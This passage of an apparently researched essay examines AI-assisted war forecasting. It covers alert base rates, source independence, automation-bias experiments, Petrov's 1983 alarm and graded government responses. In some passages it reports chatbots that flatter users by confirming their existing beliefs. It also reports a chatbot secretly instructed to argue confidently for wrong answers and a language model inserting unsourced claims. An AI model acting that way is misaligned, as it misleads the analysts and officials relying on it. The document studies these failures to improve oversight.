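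To judge whether 80% was the right number, a customer would need to see all the other forecasts the company made at about 80%. If 80% was right, roughly one in five of them should have failed. The company has not published a list of these forecasts or the number of its false alerts.

| System | Who scored it | Published result | False alerts known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBERS | MITRE, an outside body | Precision, recall and lead time over several years | Yes, as a share |
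| Raven Sentry | No published outside evaluation | About 70% accuracy | No |
| Rhombus Power | No published outside evaluation | One successful forecast | No |

Secrecy is a fair reason not to publish where a system expected an attack, but it doesn't justify withholding the totals. A company could disclose that 20 of its 50 alerts in a year had been right without giving an enemy anything useful. A government customer could insist on seeing the full log.

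### Too few major wars

There have been too few major wars to properly validate a forecast of one. The Correlates of War database, a standard academic source, lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, or about one every two years. Many involved weapons, governments and alliances that no longer exist, and only a handful were between great powers.

Major powers have gone 80 years without a nuclear war between them. The chance of such a record would be 67% if the annual risk were 0.5%, and 45% if it were 1%. The evidence therefore favours the lower estimate by a ratio of only 1.5, and it would take centuries more of peace to separate the two with any confidence. A company that claims to have measured the accuracy of its forecasts of great-power war must be counting events other than such wars.

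The usual substitute is to test on smaller and more frequent events, such as border clashes, shellings and brief incursions, which provide enough cases to estimate calibration. But a model may be good at predicting clashes and poor at predicting which of them will grow. Kushwaha and colleagues found that common indicators hardly helped to predict the size of African conflicts, which is a reason to take this problem seriously.

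Testing a system's forecasts of the steps that come before a war is more promising. If a system predicts an invasion, testers can have it forecast whether field hospitals will arrive by Friday, whether reservists will get call-up orders this month and whether embassies will send families home. They can check these forecasts within days or weeks, and each crisis provides dozens of them. A system that repeatedly predicts steps that don't happen probably overstates the risk of war too. But some attackers skip or hide these steps, so a good record on them is weak evidence of how well the system would forecast a surprise attack.

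Developers can also test with simulated wars, where they know the true probabilities and can create as many cases as they like. This works well for questions about the score itself, as in Mittermaier and colleagues' check on their small improvements. Simulation cannot show that a model forecasts real wars well, because simulated wars follow rules that the developers wrote.

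## Checking an alert when it arrives

Even a well-tested system will raise mostly false alerts if attacks are rare, so someone has to check each alert before anyone relies on it. In the earlier example, where an attack comes in 1 month out of 1,000, an alert has a 4.3% chance of being right. Good checking can raise that chance to well over half or cut it to less than 1%, while bad checking makes people more confident but hardly changes the chance.

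### Four checks, in order

Suppose a system warns that a country will attack its neighbour within a month, mainly because of a rise in reported troop movements. The reviewer should start by reading the original reports instead of the system's summary. The rise may turn out to be 40 articles about one convoy. It may also come from a sentence that a language model generated without a source, like the nuclear cargo in the Chinese ship report. Either way, the alert has lost most of its support, and the reviewer can often stop there. Tracing the evidence comes first because it takes little effort and the later checks depend on it. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know where an alert came from can't tell whether a second source is separate from the first.

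The reviewer should next list what else would be visible if the claim were true. An army that is about to invade needs ammunition, fuel, field hospitals and stocks of blood near the border. The best items to list are ones that an exercise would rarely produce, such as stocks of blood, because blood spoils within weeks and few armies would waste it on a rehearsal. The reviewer should write the list before looking for further evidence. Most tense borders have something suspicious on them in any given week, and someone who looks first will find it and count it as confirmation.

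The reviewer then looks for other evidence of an attack. Suppose satellite images show field hospitals near the border in 80% of the cases where such an alert is right and in 10% of the cases where it is false. Finding them multiplies the odds of an attack by eight, which raises the probability from 4.3% to about 26%. Finding none lowers it to about 1%, but only if the images could have shown them. If cloud covered the area all week, the probability is still 4.3%.

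Finally, the reviewer should look for a source that gets its information in a different way from the system that raised the alert, and that would have reported calm if things were calm. A defence attaché who sends a report every Friday, whatever has happened, is one example. A website that collects rumours of war is unsuitable because its editors never post about quiet weeks.

### What a second source is worth

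The value of a second source depends mostly on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two sources are independent if, once we know whether an attack is coming, an alert from one doesn't change the chance of an alert from the other.

After the first alert, the odds of an attack are 45 to 999. Suppose a second, independent system of the same quality also raises an alert. Its likelihood ratio is 45 as well, so the odds become 2,025 to 999, a probability of about 67%.

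Now suppose the second system uses the same data as the first and repeats 95% of its true alerts and 80% of its false ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, so the probability that an alert is true rises only from 4.3% to about 5% when the second system repeats it. The table applies both cases to the 90 true and 1,998 false alerts that the first system raises in 100,000 months.

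| | Independent source | Source with the same data |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts it repeats | 81 of 90 | About 86 of 90 |
| False alerts it repeats | About 40 of 1,998 | About 1,598 of 1,998 |
| Chance of an attack if it repeats the alert | 67% | 5% |
| Chance of an attack if it stays quiet | 0.5% | 1.1% |

Confirmation from the source with the same data is almost no evidence that an alert is true, although a manager who looked only at the first row would prefer that source because it confirms more of the true alerts. If it fails to confirm an alert, the probability that the alert is true still falls to about a quarter of what it was.

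Most real pairs of sources fall between these two cases, and even a little dependence makes confirmation much less reliable. Suppose one false alert in ten comes from a fault that always affects both systems, such as a duplicated news story, and the systems are otherwise independent. The second system will then repeat about 12% of the first one's false alerts instead of 2%, and a confirmed alert will have a 26% chance of being right, down from 67%. If half of the false alerts have a shared cause, the chance falls to 7%.

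An organisation can estimate this dependence from its own logs. If two systems each raise an alert in 2% of quiet months and their errors are unrelated, both should raise one in the same month about 0.04% of the time. Ten years of data on ten borders would then probably contain no more than one joint false alert. Ten would show that the systems tend to raise false alerts together, even if nobody knows why.

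### Shared models and repeated reports

Two allied agencies may have separate buildings, budgets and analysts but use the same language model to read the same feeds. If the model tends to turn "mobilisation exercise" into "mobilisation", both agencies will report a mobilisation on the same day. The two reports are much closer to the case in the second column of the table, though a minister who receives both will naturally count them as two sources.

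Buying from different developers should help, but it is unclear how much, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. Two different models will also make the same mistake if both read the same fabricated report.

Language models can also make copying harder to notice. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* quotes Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who worked on a paper about uniform writing and reasoning among people who use these models. He warns that AI-assisted writing removes signs of who wrote it. This could stop an analyst from recognising a colleague's phrasing in an allied report and guessing that both reports had one origin. Dehghani also thinks the models favour step-by-step reasoning over the less orderly methods that experienced analysts use to spot exceptions. If he is right, analysts who share a model could overlook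 the same exceptions.

Several reports of one event cause the same problem even without AI. Suppose a video of a tank convoy appears online. A news agency describes it, a research institute marks it on a map, an ally mentions it in a cable and a language model includes it in the morning briefing. If the video has a likelihood ratio of 5, it raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 0.5%. An analyst who treats the four reports as independent will multiply the odds by 5 four times and arrive at 38%.

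Analysts should count the original sources behind an alert instead of the number of reports. Agencies that exchange alerts should include the underlying evidence, so that the recipient can see when both agencies rely on the same evidence, such as a single video. They should also finish their own assessments before reading each other's. Otherwise the second agency can base its alert on the first agency's, and the first can then mistake that alert for independent confirmation.

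### The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker near Moscow reported the launch of an American intercontinental missile. The bunker controlled Oko, a network of satellites that watched for launches. The duty officer was Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the air defence forces, whose job was to notify his superiors of an attack. The computers later reported four more missiles.

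Petrov believed that the system had malfunctioned. He had learned in training that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, enough to prevent retaliation, so five made little sense. Oko was also new, and others had already questioned its reliability. Petrov waited for ground radar to confirm the launches, and it never did. Accounts differ on whether he told his superiors about the warning while he waited.

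Investigators later blamed a rare alignment of sunlight, high clouds and the satellites' orbits. The four later missile warnings came from the same satellite system on the same night, so they added very little evidence to the first. An officer who had counted them as four confirmations would have made the same mistake as the analyst with the tank convoy.

The radar was the source that could have shown the alert was false, but not immediately. It could not detect missiles below the horizon, and a missile from the United States takes about half an hour to arrive. Petrov would therefore have seen an empty radar screen for the first minutes of a real attack too. The empty screen became strong evidence that there were no missiles only after they should have come into view.

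Petrov's argument about the number of missiles was weaker than the radar evidence. It relied on a belief about how the Americans would start a war, but a planner who wanted to destroy Moscow's command posts before a larger attack might have started with a handful of missiles. Petrov was right, and Oko's record made doubt reasonable, but the same argument could have led him to dismiss a real attack.

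Popular accounts credit Stanislav Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. That is possible, since Soviet leaders were already afraid of an American strike, but they too would have known that radar showed no missiles. Engineers later reduced the problem by comparing the satellites' readings with those of a satellite in a different orbit, which also detected heat but saw the clouds from another angle. To catch an error, a second source only needs to differ from the first in whatever caused it.

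### The rule that two kinds of sensor must agree

The US military has a formal version of the check that Petrov made. Under a rule called dual phenomenology, two different kinds of source must confirm an incoming ballistic missile before a retaliatory launch. These are mostly infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket's engine, and radar, which detects radio waves reflected by the missile. Sunlight on clouds can look like engine heat to a satellite, but it can't produce a radar echo. A comparison with other sensors also showed that NORAD's 1979 alarm, caused by a training tape, was false.

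If two independent sensors each detect 90% of attacks and each give a false alarm in 2% of quiet periods, a rule that requires both to agree will cut false alarms to 0.04% of quiet periods but detect only 81% of attacks. The rule also delays confirmation until the slower sensor responds.

China probably doesn't have a two-sensor rule, according to *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, April 2026). It has the equipment for one, since it has built both infrared satellites and large radars. The US Defense Department believes China intends to use them to launch a counterstrike before an enemy's warheads land. But Richter and Tom found that Chinese military writing strongly emphasizes speed and contains little about procedures against false alarms. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical texts on AI found that the main worry in them was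 missed attacks. More recently, a director at a missile-force research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command.

Richter and Tom are also concerned about data fusion, in which software combines readings from several sensors into one verdict. Fusion reduces random noise and still works if one sensor fails, but it can hide disagreement between sensors. A combined score of 90% could come from two moderately confident sensors, or from one very confident satellite and a radar that detects nothing. Petrov faced the second situation, and an officer who saw only the combined score could not recognise it. Displaying each sensor's reading beside the combined score would solve this with almost no delay.

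Richter and Tom conclude only that China probably lacks a two-sensor rule, which seems about as strong a conclusion as the evidence allows. They accept that fusion is compatible with such a rule and that nobody outside China can be very confident about its procedures. Their main evidence is that published Chinese sources contain few signs of the rule, but states keep their launch procedures secret, so China might not publish such signs even if it had one. Chinese writers do know the danger of false alarms. One, writing in the armed forces' newspaper, cited those of 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to automate retaliation, and Richter and Tom think automated retaliation unlikely.

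Even a state that wants such a rule can't apply it to every weapon. Cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat than ballistic missiles, so infrared satellites may not be able to confirm a radar detection.

Petrov's alarm and the two-sensor rule concern missile sensors, but no sensor can directly detect a government's decision to attack. If a forecast covers the next six months, finding no field hospitals today is weak evidence against it, because the army may not have started to prepare. Forecasters have more time than missile-warning officers, though, and can repeat the search every week.

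Forecasts also need sources with different weaknesses, but using different sensors is no longer enough. A large military exercise shows up in both satellite images and radio intercepts. Both readings are correct, but they are not independent evidence of an attack, because the same exercise causes them. A useful second source must help explain why the activity is happening. It might be an informant who knows the exercise schedule, or a record of whether the same units went home on time last year.

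### Experiments on following a machine's advice

These checks work only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this willingness with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, right or wrong at random, which they could follow or ignore. The study varied whether the adviser was described as an AI system or a human analyst, and as well tested or still being tested.

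Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, the rate depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. The statistical model gives a rate of 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. People therefore seem to defer more readily when they know a little about AI and to become more careful when they know a lot.

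Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because about half of the advice was right. The most knowledgeable people changed their answers less often, which could reflect good judgement or stubbornness. There is some evidence for good judgement, because among people who had done badly in practice rounds, the accuracy of choices about whether to change an answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

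In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had attended university. After adjusting for differences such as skill at the task, they estimated that in the easier rounds cadets followed wrong AI advice 8% of the time and the others did so 18% of the time. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers after advice from a well-tested source as after advice from one still in testing.

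The academy's training may explain this, but the study can't show that it does. West Point selects its students, and the cadets took the test in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar than when the comparison group took it three years earlier. Cadets also have no experience of night shifts in a real warning centre.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make unjustified distrust far more common than unjustified trust. That figure is probably misleading, because the count of rejections seems to include cadets whose first answer was already right. The paper describes these as trials where the advice contradicted the first answer, but its total of 516 for the cadets is almost exactly the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%).

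People may defer more to a language model than to a one-word label on an aircraft, because the model also supplies an argument. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. About two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to others.

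| | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. Although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, people with access to it were more confident in their own answers than those without it (77% compared with 65%).

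Those two rates give a likelihood ratio of 1.16, almost the same as for the second system that used the same data. If reviewers of attack alerts behaved like this, their approval would raise the probability that an alert was correct from 4.3% to about 5%. An organisation could add such a review and record that a person had confirmed every alert, but the confirmed alerts would be only slightly more likely to be correct.

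People reviewing real alerts should do better than the participants, who were solving puzzles with little at stake and had no documents to check. Many of those who followed a wrong answer would have chosen it anyway, since more than half of the answers were wrong even without the chatbot. Defense One overstates the result in reporting that people relied on AI answers they knew to be wrong, because their higher confidence suggests they believed those answers. Still, the chatbot lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, even though people were free to ignore it.

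Defense One also describes a Princeton paper from February 2026 on chatbots that tend to agree with their users. The researchers compared a popular chatbot's default behaviour with giving people evidence for what they already believed, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". To an analyst who already expects an attack, such a chatbot would seem to offer a second opinion while mostly repeating the analyst's own view.

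### Accidents with Patriot and Aegis

The experiments took place on screens, without danger. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the use of two American air-defence systems in combat. The systems work in similar ways, but the army and the navy taught their crews to treat them differently.

In its guidance, the army told Patriot crews to use automatic mode by default, and critics described the crews' training as rote drill. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot wrongly identified two friendly aircraft as threats, and its missiles killed three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system needed a person's approval to fire, and the person gave it.

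The navy trained its crews to rely more on their own judgement. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats when its Aegis system correctly tracked an aircraft as a climbing civilian airliner. The crew had this reading in front of them but raised a false alert, reporting a descending military aircraft. They shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

Organisational habits can therefore cause errors in either direction, but two accidents can't show how often each kind happens or which approach is safer. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) also disputes how much of the blame belongs to crews and their training, arguing that software choices by procurement officials and contractors were central to both accidents and that a better army culture would not have prevented the Patriot failure. Both explanations could be partly right. If software choices did contribute, training reviewers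 to be sceptical will not be enough, and the people who will check the alerts should test the display while its developers can still change it.

### What helps reviewers

The most promising habit is to judge the evidence before seeing the machine's answer. Participants in the aircraft experiments had to do this, and they followed wrong advice fairly rarely. The puzzle experiment didn't require it, and participants who consulted the chatbot followed about 80% of its wrong answers. The tasks were too different for this comparison to show whether the habit helps, but a review by Romeo and Conti, which the cadet study cites, supports the general idea. It found that the best designs make people think critically and verify the output independently.

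A simple calculation also supports having the reviewer work from the raw evidence. Suppose a reviewer who does this recognises 60% of true alerts and wrongly accepts 10% of false ones. This record is mediocre, but the reviewer is still six times as likely to accept a true alert as a false one (a likelihood ratio of 6). If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the system's, the reviewer's agreement raises the probability that the alert is true from 4.3% to about 21%. Agreement from a reviewer who approves nearly everything raises it to only 5%.

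Analysts in a warning centre find it hard to assess the reports before seeing the system's output, because the alert is usually what prompts them to look. One solution is for the shift leader to give a second analyst the raw reports for several borders without saying which one set off the alert. The analyst writes down a probability of conflict for each border and only then sees the system's output. This takes perhaps an hour, which is a short delay when the forecast is about next month.

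Extra time alone helps much less. Shaw and Nave ran a second experiment in which some participants had 30 seconds per puzzle and others had no limit. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without it. Extra time helps only if people spend it on something other than the machine's answer. The British Post Office had years to check, but still wrongly prosecuted 736 of its branch managers because it trusted a faulty accounting system over the evidence in their favour.

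In a third experiment, rewarding right answers and giving immediate feedback helped somewhat, but wrong advice still made people less accurate. Warning centres often can't give immediate feedback, because they learn whether an alert was right months later or never. According to the cadet study, both simplistic and very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

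A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in the same study, found that people made more errors of this kind when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has read 500 correct summaries from a language model may therefore check the 501st less carefully. Managers can counter this by sending reviewers a few summaries with known errors each week and recording how many they catch.

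### Dismissing a correct alert

Alerts about rare attacks create the opposite habit, which is to dismiss them. If 4.3% of alerts are true, a reviewer who dismisses every alert without reading it will be right about 96% of the time but will miss every attack that the system caught. Experience reinforces the habit, since the reviewer may see twenty false alerts for each true one and could work for years without seeing a true one.

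In early October 1973, Israeli military intelligence watched Egyptian and Syrian forces gather and still judged war unlikely. Egypt had held large exercises before, so the movements alone were ambiguous. But the Soviet Union then began flying its advisers' families out of both countries, which an exercise did not explain. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. The analysts had the kind of evidence a good list of expected signs would include, but most trusted their existing view that Egypt was not ready for war.

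Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would make them more likely to dismiss a true alert. Reviewers need practice on true cases as well as false ones, and real attacks are too rare to provide enough true cases. Managers can supply old cases with the names and dates removed, half from the weeks before an attack and half from exercises that ended peacefully. They should score reviewers both on true alerts dismissed and on false alerts accepted, and remind them that true alerts are far rarer at work than in the test.

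Reviewers should also have to give a reason for dismissing an alert, just as they do for passing one on. The reason should be specific to that alert and something a colleague can check, such as "The satellite images from Tuesday show no field hospitals." "This system is always wrong" isn't enough, because it describes the system's alerts in general, and the 4.3% already accounts for how often those are false.

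Finally, reviewers should record a probability instead of marking an alert true or false. A reviewer who finds no field hospitals and lowers the probability to 1% still thinks an attack is ten times as likely as in an ordinary month. The record should therefore include a date to check again. If field hospitals arrive the following week, the next reviewer will know from the record that they are new.

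## Choosing a response to an unconfirmed alert

After checking an alert, a government has an estimated probability of attack, usually low, and has to act before anyone can know whether the alert is true. A graded response is a set of measures ordered by cost and reversibility, each with its own standard of evidence. It allows the government to take a small precaution on a weak alert without committing to a large one.

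### Five responses to one alert

Suppose a system warns a country of ten million people that its neighbour will attack within two weeks. As in the earlier example, 4.3% of such alerts are right.

| Response | Cost if the alert is false | Can the government undo it? | Could the neighbour read it as preparation for attack? | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More collection | Staff time and images | Yes, at once | Rarely | The alert alone |
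| Quiet dispersal of forces | Fuel, repairs, lost training | Yes, in days | Yes, if it notices | Original reports that a reviewer has read and found sound |
| Contact with the other side | Some embarrassment and lost secrecy | No, but little harm remains | Seldom | The same as for dispersal |
| Visible mobilisation | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Slowly | Almost certainly | Independent evidence that an exercise can't explain |
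| Use of force | A war that nobody had planned | No | It is an attack | An attack under way, confirmed by different kinds of sensor |

Collecting more intelligence has almost no downside if the method doesn't alarm the neighbouring state. Satellites are a better choice than reconnaissance flights along the border, because the neighbour can't tell whether an aircraft is looking for signs of an attack or choosing targets.

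Quiet dispersal means spreading forces out without announcing it, for example by moving fighter aircraft from one large base to several small ones so that a single raid can't destroy them all. An adversary may still see the move, since commercial satellites photograph most airfields often. Dispersing mobile nuclear missiles is much more alarming than dispersing some other weapons, because the missiles leave their garrisons to launch an attack as well as to survive one.

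Contacting the other government sometimes takes less effort than dispersing forces, and can be done first. In October 2020, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart after intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. Milley later told the Senate that he had been certain no attack was planned and had wanted to say so. Nobody can show that the call prevented anything, but it took almost no effort. But a neighbour that really is planning an attack will lie, and will learn that its preparations are visible, which may persuade it to call off the attack or bring it forward.

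Mobilisation is the first expensive step. If a country calls up 100,000 reservists and each costs $200 a day in wages and lost work, two weeks of mobilisation cost $280 million. The evening news in both countries will show the trains, roadblocks and empty offices. A country with a large standing army can wait for strong evidence, but one that depends on reservists may have to act on weaker evidence.

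A forecast alone cannot justify using force. If a system warns of an attack in the next two weeks, the neighbour may still decide not to attack, and a pre-emptive strike removes that possibility. Under the cost rule, a strike might require a 90% probability of attack, far higher than any conflict forecast has achieved for a country at peace.

Each measure should also expire after a set time, such as 72 hours, unless an official renews it and writes down why. Otherwise the response to a false alert can last for months, because officials fear being blamed for sending reservists home just before an attack.

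### How a defensive reaction produces real signs of war

In May 1967 the Soviet Union falsely told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt began moving its army into Sinai, and continued even after its chief of staff flew to Syria and found no sign of a build-up. Israel then called up its reserves, Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and on 5 June Israel attacked. Historians disagree about whether President Nasser believed the report or merely found it useful, so the war can't simply be blamed on a false warning. But because of the mobilizations that followed the report, by late May each side could see a real army across the border.

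Forecasting systems can produce large errors during this process. Suppose that a neighbour puts its air defences on high readiness in 60% of the cases where it is about to attack and 2% of the cases where it is not. The likelihood ratio is 30, so observing high readiness would raise the probability of attack from 4.3% to about 57%. But if the home government has already mobilised, a peaceful neighbour may also raise its readiness out of fear, perhaps in 80% of cases, compared with 95% for a neighbour that plans to attack. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.2, so the probability should rise only to about 5%. A system that learned the first ratio from old data will still report 57%, and the neighbour's system may be making the same error.

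The 5% does not account for the possibility that the mobilisation itself made war more likely. If the frightened neighbour strikes first, the original alert will count as correct in the event data.

Whether a build-up in which each side responds to the other dies out depends on how strongly each side reacts. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, described arms races this way in the first half of the twentieth century. If one side adds 100 military movements a day and each side answers any increase with half as many of its own, the increases settle at about 133 and 67 movements a day. If each side answers with 110%, every round trip makes the next increase 21% larger, and the build-up continues until something else stops it. Faster software shortens the time each side takes to notice an increase, but it doesn't make trucks and tanks move faster. The danger is therefore greatest for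 measures that take minutes, such as switching on targeting radars.

The home government can break the loop by recording its own actions in the warning system. Reviewers could then see what the home forces had done before each sign from the neighbour, and give more weight to signs that came before any home action. They could also check whether the neighbour is mining its border roads and preparing its own bridges for demolition, as a defender would, or clearing lanes through minefields and bringing up bridging equipment, as an attacker would.

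### What it costs to wait

Delaying mobilisation to gather more evidence is risky if the alert is true. Suppose mobilisation takes three days and an attack, if it comes, is equally likely on each of the 14 days. If the probability of an attack is 4.3%, each day of waiting adds about 0.3 percentage points to the chance that the attack will arrive before the reservists do, so three more days of collection add about 0.9 points. If satellite images over those three days are likely to settle whether the neighbour has brought up field hospitals, the wait is probably worthwhile.

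At a probability of 50%, the same three days add almost 11 points, and waiting is much harder to justify. The calculation also assumes that the date of the attack is random, but an attacker who knows how long mobilisation takes will try to strike before it finishes.

The most useful small precautions shorten the later steps of mobilisation. Officials can check that the call-up lists are current, cancel leave for the staff who run the depots and move ammunition closer to the units that would use it. Few of these precautions are visible from outside. If they cut mobilisation from three days to one, the government can wait two days longer for evidence without raising the risk of being caught unprepared.

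### Israel's two warnings in 1973

Israel faced this choice twice in one year. In the spring of 1973 it received reports that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. The chief of staff, David Elazar, took the risk more seriously, and the army began preparations known as Blue-White, which included forming new units early and moving stores towards the fronts. The preparations lasted until August, and no attack came during that time. Writers often call Blue-White a mobilisation, but accounts differ on how many reservists it involved.

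In October, Zeira again judged war unlikely. The government ordered a general call-up only on the morning of 6 October, after a well-placed Egyptian source warned that the attack would come that day. The attack began at about two in the afternoon. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, encouraged people to think that the false alarm in spring caused the surprise in autumn. In his memoirs he described the spring scare as deliberate deception. He also said that Moshe Dayan, Israel's defence minister, had complained that Sadat made him mobilise twice, at $10 million a time, so he did not believe the third threat. This is a victor's account of what his opponent said, and other evidence suggests that Egypt and Syria seriously considered attacking in May but postponed the attack.

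Michael Handel's *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* (1977) describes how a correct warning can come to look false. The warning may lead a country to mobilise, and the mobilisation may lead the enemy to put off its attack. Those who acted on the warning then lose credibility even though they may have been right. After the alert of spring 1973, Zeira's reputation was stronger, while Elazar had argued for expensive measures that seemed unnecessary.

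In *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), Uri Bar-Joseph puts far more weight on the intelligence chiefs, who held firmly to the theory that Egypt would not go to war without aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel. Zeira also declined for days to switch on special listening devices in Egypt, while his superiors believed they were on and had picked up nothing alarming.

Bar-Joseph's explanation seems stronger. Zeira had already judged war unlikely in May, before the false alarm could have influenced him, and he reasoned in much the same way in October. The alarm more plausibly increased everyone else's trust in him. It probably made his mistake harder to correct, but it can't explain why he made it.

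In October 1973, Israel's government also chose caution knowing its risks. On the morning the war began, Elazar asked to bomb the Syrian forces first. Golda Meir, the prime minister, refused because she feared that Israel would lose American support if it appeared to start the war. By then the warning was nearly certain, far more reliable than any statistical alert, but she still judged that it did not justify a first strike. The day before, Israel had asked Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, to assure the Arab states that it did not intend to attack. He passed on the assurance only hours before the war began, too late to calm anyone.

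### Whether repeated false alarms weaken the response

The political scientist Richard Betts concluded from cases like this, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), that the extra false alarms from a more sensitive warning system make people less responsive, which cancels some of the gain from missing fewer attacks. He also doubted the rule of always preparing for the worst, because following it is very expensive, may provoke the enemy, and becomes a routine that nobody takes seriously after enough false alarms.

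Betts's argument applies to a system of fixed quality whose users adjust only the alert threshold. A better system can both miss fewer attacks and raise fewer false alarms. His argument also depends on what people do after an alert. Ten false alarms would exhaust a country if it mobilised after each one, but few people might notice them if the only response was an extra day of satellite images. A graded response therefore removes part of the problem, though the analysts who order the images may still grow tired of false alarms.

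There is little data on how military staffs react to repeated false alarms, but researchers have measured the effect for weather warnings. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had volunteers decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, and failing to salt before a freeze cost much more. A computer program recommended when to salt, and the researchers varied its rate of false alarms. Very high rates led to worse decisions, but so did very low ones, because a program that rarely gives a false alarm also misses freezes. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Volunteers who were told the probability of freezing made better decisions and were more willing to follow the program's advice.

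*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compared deaths from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different shares of false warnings. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people, other things being equal. But regions with more false warnings may differ in ways that the study could not fully adjust for. In contrast, a later survey of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, by JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019), found that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took shelter.

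The finding about probabilities is the most likely to carry over to conflict warnings, because it concerns how people use uncertain advice in general. It also supports giving officials a probability instead of a bare alert. The casualty figures should not carry over, because a tornado warning reaches thousands of households, which learn within an hour whether it was right, while a war warning reaches a few officials who may never find out. Unlike a tornado, an enemy can also stage several false build-ups until the other side stops reacting, as Sadat claimed to have done. A warning office would therefore need to treat a run of false alerts about one border as possible preparation for a real attack.

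### Warnings that bring no action

People who work on conflict prevention complain less about false alerts than about correct warnings that bring no response. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN force in Rwanda, told headquarters in New York that an informant had described hidden weapons and orders to register Tutsi. The informant suspected the registration was for their extermination. Headquarters refused Dallaire permission to seize the weapons, and the genocide began in April. The weak follow-up to EU warnings that EUISS described is a milder and more ordinary example.

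The complaint that officials ignore warnings is fair, but it comes from a biased sample. Writers look back from a disaster to find the warning that officials ignored, and seldom write about ignored warnings that turned out to be false. In the test of the Water, Peace and Security tool, about four in five alerts about new conflicts were false, so an official who ignored all of them would have been right most of the time. That doesn't excuse ignoring them, but a famous ignored warning is poor evidence that officials should trust warnings more in general.

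A false alert can also do harm in a country at peace. If a public list names a country as likely to see fighting, investors and tourists may stay away, and its government may be less willing to admit mediators. A government could also use a forecast of unrest to justify arresting its opponents. Hardly anyone has measured how often these harms occur. Sending the alert privately to an aid agency avoids most of them.

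Misdirected aid is easier to estimate. Suppose a fund can pay for prevention in ten districts, new violence breaks out in 2% of all districts, and one alert in five is right. If the fund follows the alerts, it will choose an average of two districts where violence was coming, compared with 0.2 if it chooses at random. Most of the money still goes to districts that would have stayed peaceful, but the alerts are ten times better than chance. The fair comparison is with the fund's own regional experts, who also do better than chance, but few organisations have tested their experts this way.

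In prevention work, failing to act is probably a larger problem than acting on a false alert, as long as the response is something like mediation or water supplies, which also does some good in a peaceful district. Acting on a false alert becomes a more serious problem when the response involves soldiers, sanctions or a public accusation.

### American rules on acting on a warning

Very few published rules state who may act on an AI-assisted warning or what evidence they need. Officials told CNN that the United States lacks a single set of standards even for verifying AI output. The Pentagon's January 2026 *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* mainly orders the armed forces to adopt AI much faster, including for battle management and decision support. It treats slow adoption as a greater risk than imperfect systems, and it gives commanders little guidance on how much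 evidence to require before acting on a chatbot's report.

A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires that the weapons be thoroughly tested and that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. But the directive covers weapons, and a false report can start an operation that involves no autonomous weapons. In the Chinese ship case, people made every decision, so a rule requiring human involvement would have made no difference.

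Most promises about nuclear weapons have the same gap. The United States, Britain and France have all committed to human control over nuclear use. The American commitment, in the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, goes further than most because it requires a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as executing it. That wording covers the warning stage but doesn't specify what the person there must check. The requirement that two kinds of sensor agree on a missile attack does specify a check, as does the intelligence directive that makes analysts describe their sources.

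### Agreements between the United States and China

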